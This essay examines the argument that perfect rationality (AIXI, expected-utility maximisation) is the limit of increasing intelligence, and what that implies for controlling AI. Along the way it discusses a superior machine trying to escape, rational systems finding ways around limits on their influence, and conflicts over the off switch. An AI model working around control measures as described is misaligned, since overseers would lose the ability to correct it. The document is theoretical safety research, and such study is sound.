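# Perfect rationality as the limit of increasing intelligence, and what it can tell us about controlling AI

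## What does it mean to call perfect rationality the limit of increasing intelligence?

In economics and decision theory, a perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, meaning the action whose possible results are best on average, weighted by how probable the agent thinks each result is. No real machine does this outside toy problems, because the necessary computation takes time. Some researchers in AI control theory study such agents anyway. They ask whether a perfectly rational machine would let people switch it off, or whether it would interfere with the process that rewards it, and they hope the answers will apply to future machines whose design nobody yet knows. They usually justify this hope by arguing that systems come closer to perfect rationality as they grow more intelligent, so the perfectly rational agent is the right thing to study. We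 will call this the limit argument.

The wording comes from Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), who developed a way to read from a diagram of an agent's situation which things the agent would gain from observing or influencing. Among the method's limitations, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* says near the end that it assumes perfect rationality throughout, which is "almost always unrealistic". The paper defends the assumption in two sentences, on the grounds that rational behaviour is "an important limit point of increasing intelligence", so describing it gives a clue to what the agent "strives towards". It cites *Universal Intelligence* by Legg and Hutter (2007) for the claim about the limit point. Shane Legg is an author of both papers.

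A year earlier, Everitt and Hutter (2018) defended much the same assumption in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*. They conceded that practical agents are rarely perfectly Bayesian, but gave two reasons for studying agents that are. The first is that the theory is convenient to work with, because it is powerful and consistent. The second is the limit argument that any intelligent agent has an incentive to come closer to the Bayesian ideal, so "we may expect agents to converge" on it as their intelligence increases. They support the claim about incentives by citing the statistician Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived expected-utility maximisation from axioms about preference, and Omohundro (2007), who argued in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* that self-improvement makes systems converge on an architecture taken from John von Neumann's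 work on economics.

### The vocabulary, in one small game

Legg and Hutter describe a simple game that illustrates nearly all the terms the argument needs. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle, a player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins, and a wrong guess wins nothing.

The *agent* is the player, who chooses the actions. The *environment* is whatever tosses the coins and pays out. A *history* is a record of their interaction so far. For example, the agent guessed one, saw two heads and won nothing, then guessed one again, saw one head and won a dollar. A *policy* is a rule that says what the agent does after every possible history. "Always guess one" is a policy, and so is "guess one until two heads have come up five times in a row, then guess two". Because a policy specifies only the agent's actions, two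 machines that work completely differently inside can follow the same one.

A *utility function* gives each possible outcome or history a number, higher for those the agent prefers. In the coin game, this number can be the dollars won. *Expected utility* is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. Two fair coins show exactly one head half the time and two heads a quarter of the time, so guessing one has an expected utility of 50 cents and guessing two has an expected utility of 25 cents.

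The player may not know that the coins are fair, though. An agent with *Bayesian beliefs* gives a probability to each hypothesis about its environment, and after every observation it shifts probability towards the hypotheses that made the observation likely. Suppose the player starts out thinking there is a 90% chance that the coins are fair and a 10% chance that they are trick coins with heads on both sides. A guess of one is then worth 45 cents and a guess of two 32.5. If the first toss gives two heads, the probability of trick coins rises from 10% to about 31%, because trick coins always land that way and fair coins do so one time in four. A guess of two is now worth about 48 cents and a guess of one about 35, so a perfectly rational player switches to guessing two.

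Everitt and Hutter put this in general form. Write $\nu$ for a possible environment and $\xi$ for the agent's beliefs, a probability distribution over a list of such environments. The probability that the agent gives to a history $h$ is

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{\nu} \xi(\nu)\,\nu(h),$$

the chance that each environment would produce $h$, weighted by how much the agent believes in that environment. With a utility function $u$ over whole histories, the optimal policy is the one that does best on average by the agent's own lights (their notation is slightly fuller):

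$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}[\,u \mid \pi\,].$$

Perfect rationality doesn't require the agent to be right about the world. Everitt and Hutter do not usually insist that the true environment be on the agent's list. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian write that "perfect rationality does not require omniscience", because the expectation is taken over the agent's own beliefs. Legg and Hutter give an example in which a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?". The player wins the note by saying Yes and loses it by saying No. By the thirteenth note any sensible player has settled on Yes, and has no way of knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says Yes in that round. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say No and live, but Yes was still the most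 intelligent answer given what the sensible player knew.

The formula does not restrict the agent's goals, either. For example, $u$ could be the number of chess games won, and a machine that maximised it perfectly would have no other goal. This is much of why people who worry about controlling AI are interested in the ideal.

Perfect rationality makes no allowance for limits on computation. Russell and Subramanian mention a chess program that always finds the right move but may take $10^{50}$ times too long. Such a program is not perfectly rational, because the definition requires the best action at every instant. Two related ideas do allow for these limits. *Bounded rationality*, which the economist Herbert Simon proposed for study, means choosing with limited time and powers of deliberation, for example by stopping at the first option that is good enough. *Bounded optimality*, the standard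 that Russell and Subramanian prefer, means running the best program that a given machine can run in a given environment.

### Four claims inside one phrase

Everitt and his co-authors do not spell out how one gets from "limit point" to conclusions about real machines. Written out in full, the argument needs four steps:

1. The perfectly rational agent is at the top of the scale of intelligence.
2. Systems move towards that ideal as they become more capable.
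3. Systems near the ideal behave like the ideal.
4. Researchers can therefore analyse control problems at the ideal, whatever the machine's architecture.

The word "limit" makes it easy to confuse the first two. The numbers ½, ¾, ⅞ and so on have the limit 1, because they get as close to 1 as you like without reaching it. They are also all less than 2, but they never get near it. The top of the scale of intelligence might be like the 1 or like the 2. A proof that no agent can outscore the perfectly rational one doesn't show whether the machines people build will approach it or level off far below, so the claim that they will approach it needs a separate argument.

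The third step also needs its own defence, because a player can score almost as well as a perfectly rational one and still behave differently. Suppose each coin in the coin game lands heads slightly less than two times in three. One head and two heads are almost equally common, at about 44% each, but one head is slightly more common. A perfectly rational player who knows this always guesses one. A player who always guesses two wins almost as much money but never makes the same guess. Whether the cases that matter for control are like this is an open question at this point.

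The fourth step makes the argument attractive. In the introduction to their report, Everitt and Hutter write that controlling a machine that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks would mean controlling something more intelligent than ourselves, which may be nearly impossible if the gap is large and the machine is trying to escape. People's advantage is that they design the machine and can choose its goals. To choose well, they would like to know what a very capable system would do with a given goal before that system exists. A result about the best policy could provide that knowledge, since a policy leaves out what goes on inside the machine.

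"Whatever the architecture" is a little too strong, though. Everitt and colleagues point out that different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams, and so to different incentives. Their analysis depends on what the agent is optimising and what information it has, but not on how it computes its decisions.

### A forecast, or a direction?

One can read the limit argument as a prediction that advanced AI systems will behave more or less as perfectly rational agents would, or as the weaker claim that the ideal shows what a system is striving towards, however far short it falls. The prediction requires the second and third steps to hold in full, whereas the weaker claim can do without most of that but supports correspondingly weaker conclusions. Some sources make the prediction, others make the weaker claim, and some switch between the two within a page.

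The AI researcher Steve Omohundro makes this prediction most clearly. In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) said that whichever design you start from, such as neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem-provers, self-improvement "causes all systems to converge onto this small class of rational economic systems". He added that classical economic theory would describe AIs much better than it describes people. Later, in *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) called rational systems "a kind of attracting surface" for systems that improve themselves. But he said only that a sufficiently powerful system should closely approximate the optimal behaviour "for its level of resources". Taken strictly, this predicts something like bounded optimality. It predicts perfect rationality only if systems also keep acquiring resources and grow more rational as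 they do, which Omohundro claims too.

The philosopher Adam Bales gives a more careful version of the prediction in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*. He sets out an argument, inspired by Omohundro and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, that we should expect artificial general intelligence to behave *as if* it maximised expected utility. This prediction is about choices, so a system could satisfy it without containing an explicit utility function.

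In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, David Krueger suspects that belief in this prediction underlies many disagreements among AI safety researchers. If the prediction is true, methods that try to limit an AI's influence will probably fail, because the system will find ways around them. Krueger doubts that it is true, and thinks that imperfectly rational agents will sometimes try to become more rational but may stop short of perfect rationality. That alone would not be very reassuring, because a system could keep a few biases that it doesn't try to correct and still be far more rational than any human.

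Everitt and Hutter make both claims. They write "We may expect agents to converge", which is a hedged prediction. A paragraph earlier, they justify their interest in the optimal policy with the weaker claim that it is a good indication of what the agent will strive towards. They are wary of applying either claim to the neural networks of their day. In the rough correspondence they sketch, the effectively different settings of a network's parameters correspond to hypotheses, and the network's tendency to favour some settings corresponds to prior belief. But a network's response to new data falls short of a proper Bayesian update, and they warn readers not to over-interpret what results about Bayesian agents imply for practical ones.

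Only the weaker reading remains in the 2019 paper. Everitt and colleagues equate what the agent strives towards with its incentives. This is a modest claim, because they say an agent has an incentive to observe something if the best expected utility it could achieve with that observation is strictly higher than the best it could achieve without it. Their running example is a system that recommends how many calories a user should eat, with the user's fitness as its objective. The right answer depends on how active the user is, but the system cannot measure this and sees only a step count. It therefore has an incentive to observe physical activity. It has no incentive to observe another program's estimate of walking distance based on the step count alone, because the estimate adds no information to the step count.

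Both halves of that comparison assume an optimal policy. A badly trained recommender might rely heavily on the distance estimate and never learn to infer activity, and the statement about its incentives would still be true. An incentive in this sense is a fact about what would help achieve a given objective. It applies to a real system only if the system is pursuing the objective the analyst wrote down, and only to the extent that the system is good at finding what helps achieve it. The weaker reading doesn't require a forecast that machines will become perfectly rational, but it still requires the assumption that the analyst has written down the objective the system is pursuing.

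The remaining work, which the "limit point" sentence cites, supports neither reading. Legg and Hutter propose a numerical scale of intelligence and identify the agent at the top of it, an ideal called AIXI that no computer could run. They describe its score as an upper bound and insist that they are offering a definition of intelligence, not a practical test. Their convergence result concerns how AIXI's own performance improves with experience inside an environment, and has no bearing on whether successive generations of real machines come to resemble AIXI. Their paper bears on only the first of the four steps, and only for readers who accept their scale.

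## Is the most intelligent possible agent a perfectly rational one?

The first step of the limit argument is that the perfectly rational agent is the most intelligent one possible. Whether that is true depends on how intelligence is measured. Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned that definition into a formula, under which the first step is true almost by definition. But which agent scores highest depends on a seemingly technical choice in the formula.

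### From a sentence to a number

In the formula, achieving goals means collecting reward. With each observation, the environment sends the agent a reward, which is a number, such as the one or zero dollars that the coin game pays. Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, which keeps totals finite. The *value* of policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, written $V_\mu^\pi$, is the total reward that an agent with that policy can expect there.

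Legg and Hutter take the wide range of environments to be every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. There are infinitely many of these, so some must count for more than others. They give more weight to simpler ones, arguing that intelligent people prefer simple explanations and that IQ tests reward them for it. For example, a test that asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 expects the answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

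They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, $K(\mu)$. This is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment to some fixed general-purpose computer, the *reference machine*. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, whereas a trillion random coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. The Legg-Hutter intelligence of a policy is then

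$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi,$$

where $E$ is the set of all these environments. In words, it is the agent's performance everywhere, added up with simple environments counting most.

The score favors agents that do well in many environments. Legg and Hutter compare Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, with a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after each observation. The learner takes the action with the best record nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere, while Deep Blue can only play chess.

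### Why a rational agent comes out on top

Suppose someone draws an environment at random, giving each $\mu$ the probability $2^{-K(\mu)}$, and puts the agent in it without saying which one it is. (These probabilities add up to less than 1, so count the remainder as a draw that pays nothing.) The agent's expected reward is the probability of each environment times its value there, summed over all environments. That is the formula for $\Upsilon$. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, write $\xi$ for the mixture of environments and $w_\nu$ for the weight of each one, which gives

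$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu V_\nu^\pi = V_\xi^\pi.$$

The intelligence score is therefore an expected utility, where the utility is total reward and the beliefs are the weights. AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises this score, so no agent can outscore it. At every step it considers all computable environments, weighs each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, notes that AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment, but that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this simplicity prior.

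A perfectly rational agent need not be the most intelligent one, because perfect rationality allows any utility function. Leike and Hutter describe AIXI's "twin sister", an agent that minimises expected reward. It is as rational as AIXI and as hard to build, since swapping high rewards for low ones turns one problem into the other, yet it has the lowest intelligence score. The highest-scoring agent is thus a perfectly rational one with a particular goal, and perfectly rational agents with other goals can score anywhere below it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) loosens the restriction to one goal by extending AIXI from rewards to any continuous utility function.

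The proof won't persuade people who define intelligence differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whom Legg and Hutter quote, defines it as the ability to make optimal use of limited resources, including time. That definition hardly applies to an agent with unlimited computation. Legg and Hutter left efficiency out on purpose. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we would not call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. That seems right about ordinary usage, but leaving out efficiency means that their theorem doesn't identify the best program for any actual machine. Others object to the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) treats Legg and Hutter's definition as a conscientious attempt but rejects basing the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations.

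### A different scale for every reference machine

Even someone who accepts all of this still has to pick a reference machine. Imagine that there are only three environments, and two agents with these results:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Value for A | Value for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

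Agent A scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003, or about 0.253. Agent B scores about 0.241, so A is slightly more intelligent. Another reference machine might have built-in instructions that happen to make the second environment easier to describe than the first, so that their complexities swap. A's score then falls to about 0.166 and B's rises to about 0.278, which puts B well ahead even though neither agent has changed.

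Which agent is most intelligent can also change. Suppose an environment with a complexity of 2 bits rewards only agents whose first move is left, and one with a complexity of 3 bits rewards only agents whose first move is right. The best agent goes left. If the complexities are swapped, the best agent goes right. Both agents are perfectly rational, but they started with different beliefs.

Mathematicians who work with Kolmogorov complexity usually ignore the choice of reference machine, because changing it alters the complexity of anything by at most a constant, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. This is usually harmless for prediction. A predictor that weighs hypotheses by simplicity makes a limited number of mistakes on any computable sequence of bits, and a worse machine only adds a fixed number to that limit. In the intelligence score, however, the constant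 appears in an exponent, so one bit doubles or halves a weight, and a hundred bits can change it by a factor of about $10^{30}$. Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a new reference machine could change how agents rank, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines if the reference machine was simple.

### How a rational agent gets stuck

Leike and Hutter showed that the effect can be as large as you like, even for AIXI. Their main construction, the *dogmatic prior*, starts from any computable policy, such as "do nothing". It assigns about 99% of the probability to the hypothesis that the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows this policy, but gives zero reward forever once the agent departs from it. It divides the rest among all computable environments, so that each gets some. AIXI with this prior will do nothing for as long as it expects doing nothing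 to yield more than about 1% of the maximum reward.

The agent cannot learn that the hypothesis is false while it obeys, because the hypothesis then makes the same predictions as its rivals. It could test the hypothesis only by disobeying, but it calculates that disobeying would yield less than 1% of the maximum value, so it never finds out that the threat was false. A predictor can recover from a bad prior because it receives the same data whatever it predicts, whereas an agent's data depend on its actions.

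Leike and Hutter show how badly AIXI can do as a result. If the policy in question predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will follow it and do worse than someone guessing by coin toss. Given a row of slot machines, AIXI can get stuck on any machine that pays something on average. An AIXI built with one reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a scale defined by another. Conversely, any computable policy, including "do nothing", can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. If the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, there is even a reference machine that gives all policies the same score. It scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before the environment receives them, so the agent's choices don't affect its expected reward.

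Pareto optimality does not depend on weights, but it cannot set AIXI apart from other agents. An agent is *Pareto optimal* if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, and Leike and Hutter later proved that every other policy is too. Take any policy $\pi$ and a rival that does better in some environment. The two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives full reward forever to an agent that acts as $\pi$ does and none to any other. The rival does worse than $\pi$ there, so it does not do at least as well as $\pi$ in every environment.

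Legg and Hutter also cited a theorem that AIXI converges to optimal performance wherever a general agent can. Leike and Hutter reply that this theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no policy converges to optimal performance in all of them. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

The phrase "the limit of increasing intelligence" therefore refers to many agents, one or more for each set of starting beliefs, and they may do opposite things. All of them are perfectly rational, so an agent at the top of the scale is still a rational one. But we can predict almost nothing about what a machine will do from knowing only that it is near the top of such a scale. This objection applies to results about control that assume the agent will explore or discover the truth about its situation, but not to results that hold for perfectly rational agents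 whatever they believe.

### The defenders' replies

One reply is that the bad reference machines are artificial, and that a natural machine would cause no such trouble. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists identifying natural machines as an open problem. The physicist Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can imitate them, but found that the ranking he sought does not exist. Another idea is to require that the chosen machine and some standard one can imitate each other with short programs. Leike and Hutter object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. Their figures also suggest that this requirement would struggle to exclude dogmatism about simple policies. For the dogmatic prior with the 1% threshold, the bad machine needs at most 7 extra bits to imitate the good one. In the other direction, the number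 of extra bits is a fixed overhead plus the complexity of the favoured policy and threshold, and "do nothing" is a very simple policy. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), repeats that AIXI can have no guarantee of the kind that makes the choice of machine harmless in prediction.

Other defenders would change the agent or its experience. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, blames the problem on AIXI's lack of exploration and mentions that it could be avoided by making the agent explore more or by starting it off with a good history.

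Extra exploration does secure convergence, but it has two drawbacks. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proved that no agent can satisfy a strong requirement of eventually acting optimally in every computable environment. Catt explains that this rules out only agents that never randomise, and describes a randomising agent called Inq that meets the requirement. But the same thesis shows that any agent with such a guarantee eventually becomes incapacitated, because it has to keep trying things and some of them are traps. Such an agent is also not perfectly rational, because AIXI already explores exactly as much as its beliefs make worthwhile, and an agent that explores more is not maximising expected utility under its own beliefs.

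An agent that starts with a good history is still rational. One unpunished departure from "do nothing" in that history would refute the dogmatic hypothesis described above, but not a similar hypothesis in which the punishments begin next year. So how much history is enough still depends on the prior.

AIXI's defenders still treat it as the ideal but now claim less for it. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024), in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, still call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Cole Wyeth, a researcher in the field, says in an online discussion titled *new intro textbook on aixi* that their book includes Leike's results and is less optimistic about convergence than Hutter's earlier one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also calls AIXI a gold standard, but says a few lines later that a bad prior can stop it from ever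 acting optimally.

Genewein and colleagues say they use the score as a way to think about what happens as the range of tasks grows, and do not take it literally. They admit that the choice of reference machine may matter in practice, and suggest training a general predictor on as much data from interesting sources as people can collect. This is the good-history reply on a much larger scale, and it is somewhat plausible for systems that learn from much of the internet. An agent that has read about millions of people doing things without being sent to hell is less likely to be dogmatic. But what such systems approach as they become more intelligent would then also depend on their data.

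### What a computer can reach

No computer can run AIXI. It would have to find the complexity of each environment, which means finding the shortest program that describes that environment. No general procedure can do this, because some candidate programs run forever and there is no general way to tell which. Even if all the complexities were known, averaging over every possible future would be infeasible in practice.

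Computable agents can still score as close to AIXI as you like. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table. They discount later rewards, so what happens after some number of steps hardly affects the score. The table lists what AIXI would do after every possible history up to that point, and the agent repeats one arbitrary action from then on. If each reward counts for 5% less than the one before, an agent that copies AIXI's first 90 actions scores within 0.01 of AIXI.

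This agent exists only as a mathematical object. Even if it could observe only two different things at each step, its table would need about $10^{27}$ entries, and there is no general method for working them out. It also behaves nothing like AIXI after the ninetieth step.

Other approximations of AIXI are explicit algorithms. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXItl, a computable agent that does better than any other agent limited to programs of length $l$ and computation time $t$ per step. Its own computation time per step is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For 100-bit programs, about the length of a dozen characters of text, AIXItl needs about $10^{30}$ times as much computation as the agents it outperforms. Wyeth notes that a good approximation of AIXI is computable in the limit, which means that a program can keep revising its answer until it settles on a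 good one, without ever being able to signal that it has settled.

More practical versions give up generality. Catt describes an agent that considers only environments in which the next observation depends on a fixed number of recent events, and that samples possible futures instead of examining them all. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that a single agent learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and simplified poker without being given the rules.

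Genewein and colleagues conclude from this that intelligence lies on a continuum with AIXI as its endpoint, which ever more powerful systems can approach from below. Once someone has fixed the reference machine, the mathematics does show that such a path exists. They also say that brute-force methods need very rapidly growing computation for each further gain, and that AIXI theory is not the main driver of modern AI development.

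### Does a higher score mean more control?

The first step matters little for safety unless the score measures more than a kind of academic ability. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, claim that it "measures what matters for control". They write that the more intelligent an agent is, the more control it has over whatever is relevant to its goals. If two agents with significantly different scores have conflicting goals in a shared environment, the more intelligent one will typically succeed.

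This is partly right. Many computable environments contain opponents, some of them formidable. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play is short, and although it would take extremely long to run, running time does not affect the score. An agent with a very high score must therefore cope well with opponents. It must also learn quickly, which helps in almost any contest.

But an agent with a higher average score across all environments can still do worse in a particular one. Deep Blue scores lower than the crude table-keeping learner but would beat it at chess every time. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) makes the same point with cars. You would not want to ride in a car driven by AIXI, which starts out knowing nothing about roads, although Google's driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving. Genewein and colleagues agree that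 a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a particular set of tests. AIXI is sure to overtake it only if the tests become broad enough and both have learned from the same data.

The weights make this gap enormous. Suppose the shortest description of the world in which the conflict takes place is 1,000 bits long, about as much information as 125 characters of plain text. The true length is surely far greater, but even at 1,000 bits, everything an agent does in that world adds at most $2^{-1000}$ to its score, which is less than $10^{-300}$. One agent could therefore outscore another by a wide margin and still lose every fight in our world. To rule this out, Everitt, Lea and Hutter need the further premise that agents that do well in simple environments also do well in ours. That premise is plausible for a general learner with time to learn, but less so if the conflict ends quickly.

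The choice of reference machine is a problem here as well. In the three-environment example, agent A scores higher than agent B on one machine and lower on the other, but if they fought, the winner would not depend on which machine we used to score them.

The score also ignores differences in starting resources, because it compares agents by putting each in the same position in the same environment. In a real conflict, one side may own the factories, the money and the off switch. A strong chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a weaker one. Genewein and colleagues list limits that apply to any superintelligence, including that many experiments have to run in real time and that moving matter takes time and energy, so superior intelligence need not make up for a bad position quickly. The claim by Everitt, Lea and Hutter, which they qualify with "typically", is most likely to hold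 where the two sides have comparable resources and the gap in ability extends to the things they are fighting over.

Weighting environments by how much they resemble the real world would make more sense for predicting who would win. Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the score to tasks of present and future human interest, but warn that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees. The first step of the limit argument would still hold, because whatever the weights are, the agent with the highest weighted average reward is the one that maximises expected reward with those weights as its starting beliefs. That agent would still be perfectly rational, but it would no longer be AIXI, so theorems about AIXI would not automatically apply to it.

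## Must an agent that cannot be exploited maximise expected utility?

Another argument for expected-utility maximisation doesn't depend on a scale of intelligence or a reference machine. If an agent's choices are inconsistent, someone can offer it a series of trades that each look attractive but together leave it paying for nothing. A very capable agent would presumably avoid this. If maximising expected utility were the only protection, very capable agents would have to do it, whatever their goals. The argument combines a theorem from the 1940s with stories about trading, and people can easily think the theorem proves more than it does.

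### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares *lotteries*. A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of a holiday and a 70% chance of nothing. A certain outcome counts as a lottery too. They put four conditions, or axioms, on the agent's preferences:

1. *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
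2. *Transitivity*: if it finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then it finds X at least as good as Z.
3. *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 10% chance of X to a 10% chance of Y, provided that the other 90% is the same in both cases. The same goes for any other probability above zero.
4. *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it will give up Y for a gamble between X and Z when Z is improbable enough, and will keep Y when X is improbable enough.

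The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function $u$ on outcomes such that, for all lotteries,

$$X \text{ is at least as good as } Y \iff \mathbb{E}[u(X)] \ge \mathbb{E}[u(Y)].$$

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences. Suppose it prefers a holiday to a dinner, and a dinner to nothing. Give the holiday a utility of 1 and nothing a utility of 0. By continuity, some chance of the holiday is exactly as good as a certain dinner. If that chance is 30%, the dinner gets a utility of 0.3. By independence, we can replace the dinner in any lottery with a 30% chance of the holiday. A lottery that gives the dinner half the time and the holiday 10% of the time is therefore as good as a 25% chance of the holiday, so the agent would rather have the dinner for certain.

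The agent need not calculate any of this. The theorem gives a way to describe the agent's preferences without specifying which outcomes it likes, and it does not involve losing money. Leonard Savage's theorem, which Everitt and Hutter cite for the limit argument, has the same form but also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

### Paying to go in circles

The link to losing money comes from *money pumps*, series of trades that an agent accepts one by one but that leave it worse off by its own standards. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each strongly enough to pay 1 for the swap. Starting with A, it pays 1 to swap A for C, 1 to swap C for B, and 1 to swap B for A. It now has what it started with and is 3 poorer. Its preferences haven't changed, so it will accept the same trades again and lose another 3.

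Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version with taxis in Arbital's online reference article *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Someone who starts in Berkeley, prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose, and pays $50 for each ride, spends $150 to end up back in Berkeley. Yudkowsky remarks in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that any consistent ordering of the cities would avoid this.

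Violating independence can also lead to losses. When people choose between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, most take the certain million. When they choose between a 10% chance of $1 million and a 9% chance of $5 million, most take the 9% chance. No utility function over these sums fits both choices. If $0 has utility 0 and $5 million has utility 1, the first choice implies that the utility of $1 million is above 0.9, and the second implies that it is below 0.9.

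Yudkowsky shows how this pattern can lose you money. A switch decides which of the second pair of gambles you get, and it starts at the 10% chance of $1 million. You pay a cent to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. Then someone rolls the first of two ten-sided dice. Nine times in ten, you win nothing wherever the switch is set. Otherwise, you now have a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million. You prefer the certain $1 million, so you pay another cent to move the switch back. You would have been a cent or two better off leaving the switch alone, whatever the dice showed.

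These pumps work on agents that consider each offer without looking ahead to later ones. Foresight can protect even an agent with circular preferences. Suppose the first agent knows all three offers in advance, and that a refusal ends the trading. It can see that if it swapped C for B, it would then pay for A and finish 3 poorer. It would rather keep C than end up there, so it pays 1 for C and refuses the next swap, leaving it with something it prefers to A. Philosophers who want to defend the axioms have to design pumps that work even on an agent that knows every offer in advance.

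### From avoiding losses to looking rational

Yudkowsky's argument about advanced AI begins with the claim that incoherent choices correspond to visible waste. It continues that strong and general pressure to perform well removes waste wherever a better alternative is cheap to find. The agent might notice that it is $150 poorer and still in Berkeley, and change its own habits. Its programmers might notice first, or a training process that rewards results might wear the habit away. None of them needs to have heard of decision theory. (Yudkowsky adapted the taxi example from Omohundro, who relied on the same kind of pressure.)

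The conclusion is weaker than the article's title suggests. Yudkowsky thinks that perfect coherence would take too much computation. Suppose a lemma makes a theorem easy to prove. An agent asked about the theorem alone might give it a 40% chance of being true. Asked whether the theorem and the lemma are both true, it might notice the proof and answer 70%. Two statements can't be more likely to be true together than either is alone, but an agent with limited time will sometimes make this mistake. Yudkowsky expects that people won't be able to predict any large incoherence in an advanced agent's behaviour. If a flaw is simple enough for us to predict and harmful enough to the agent to matter, the agent could have found it and removed it.

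An agent could look faultless to us and still be some way short of perfectly rational. A chess grandmaster's play is far from perfect, and a strong engine can predict where the grandmaster will go wrong, but a beginner cannot.

The Arbital article also lists ways in which the argument could fail. Some incoherence might not harm the agent, in which case nothing would remove it. Engineers might get a powerful system by running fixed algorithms on a huge amount of hardware and preventing it from modifying itself. There might even be something better than probability theory and decision theory. Yudkowsky concludes that a safe method of development should not depend on advanced agents becoming coherent unless it has further safeguards. His caution is relevant when people use the limit argument to justify a whole research programme.

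### Would a capable system bother?

Adam Bales sets out the careful version of the argument described earlier in order to reject it. The argument requires a money pump for every axiom, and Bales finds none for continuity. The closest he comes is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some terrible outcome, and the same to avoid a 1% or one-in-a-trillion risk. That looks odd, but the agent gets a lower risk for its penny, so it isn't a sure loss. An AI that regarded infinite suffering as infinitely bad might deliberately behave this way.

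Bales's larger doubt is whether immunity to money pumps is worth having. A pump does no harm unless somebody knows the agent's preferences, wants to exploit them and has the goods to trade. Anyone who wants to take an agent's money has easier methods, such as fraud, threats or knowing more about the stock market, and these also work on perfect expected-utility maximisers. An agent that spends time making its preferences consistent also has less time to learn about the stock market. Bales also points to company boards. If three directors rank three plans differently, a majority can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, yet companies that vote this way survive in highly competitive markets. He calls such evidence handwavy, which seems fair, since a board is not much like a single trained system.

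Bales raises a stranger problem for an AI that designs its successor. Suppose the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A successor with consistent preferences must lack one of these preferences. If it prefers A to C, it will spend resources on replacing C with A, which the first AI thinks makes things worse. So an incoherent agent's own preferences don't always give it a reason to build a coherent successor.

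Bales allows that pressure to perform may still push AI systems closer to expected-utility maximisation than they would otherwise be, especially in situations that they often face and that carry a serious risk of exploitation. Such a tendency supports the weaker reading of the limit argument better than it supports the forecast.

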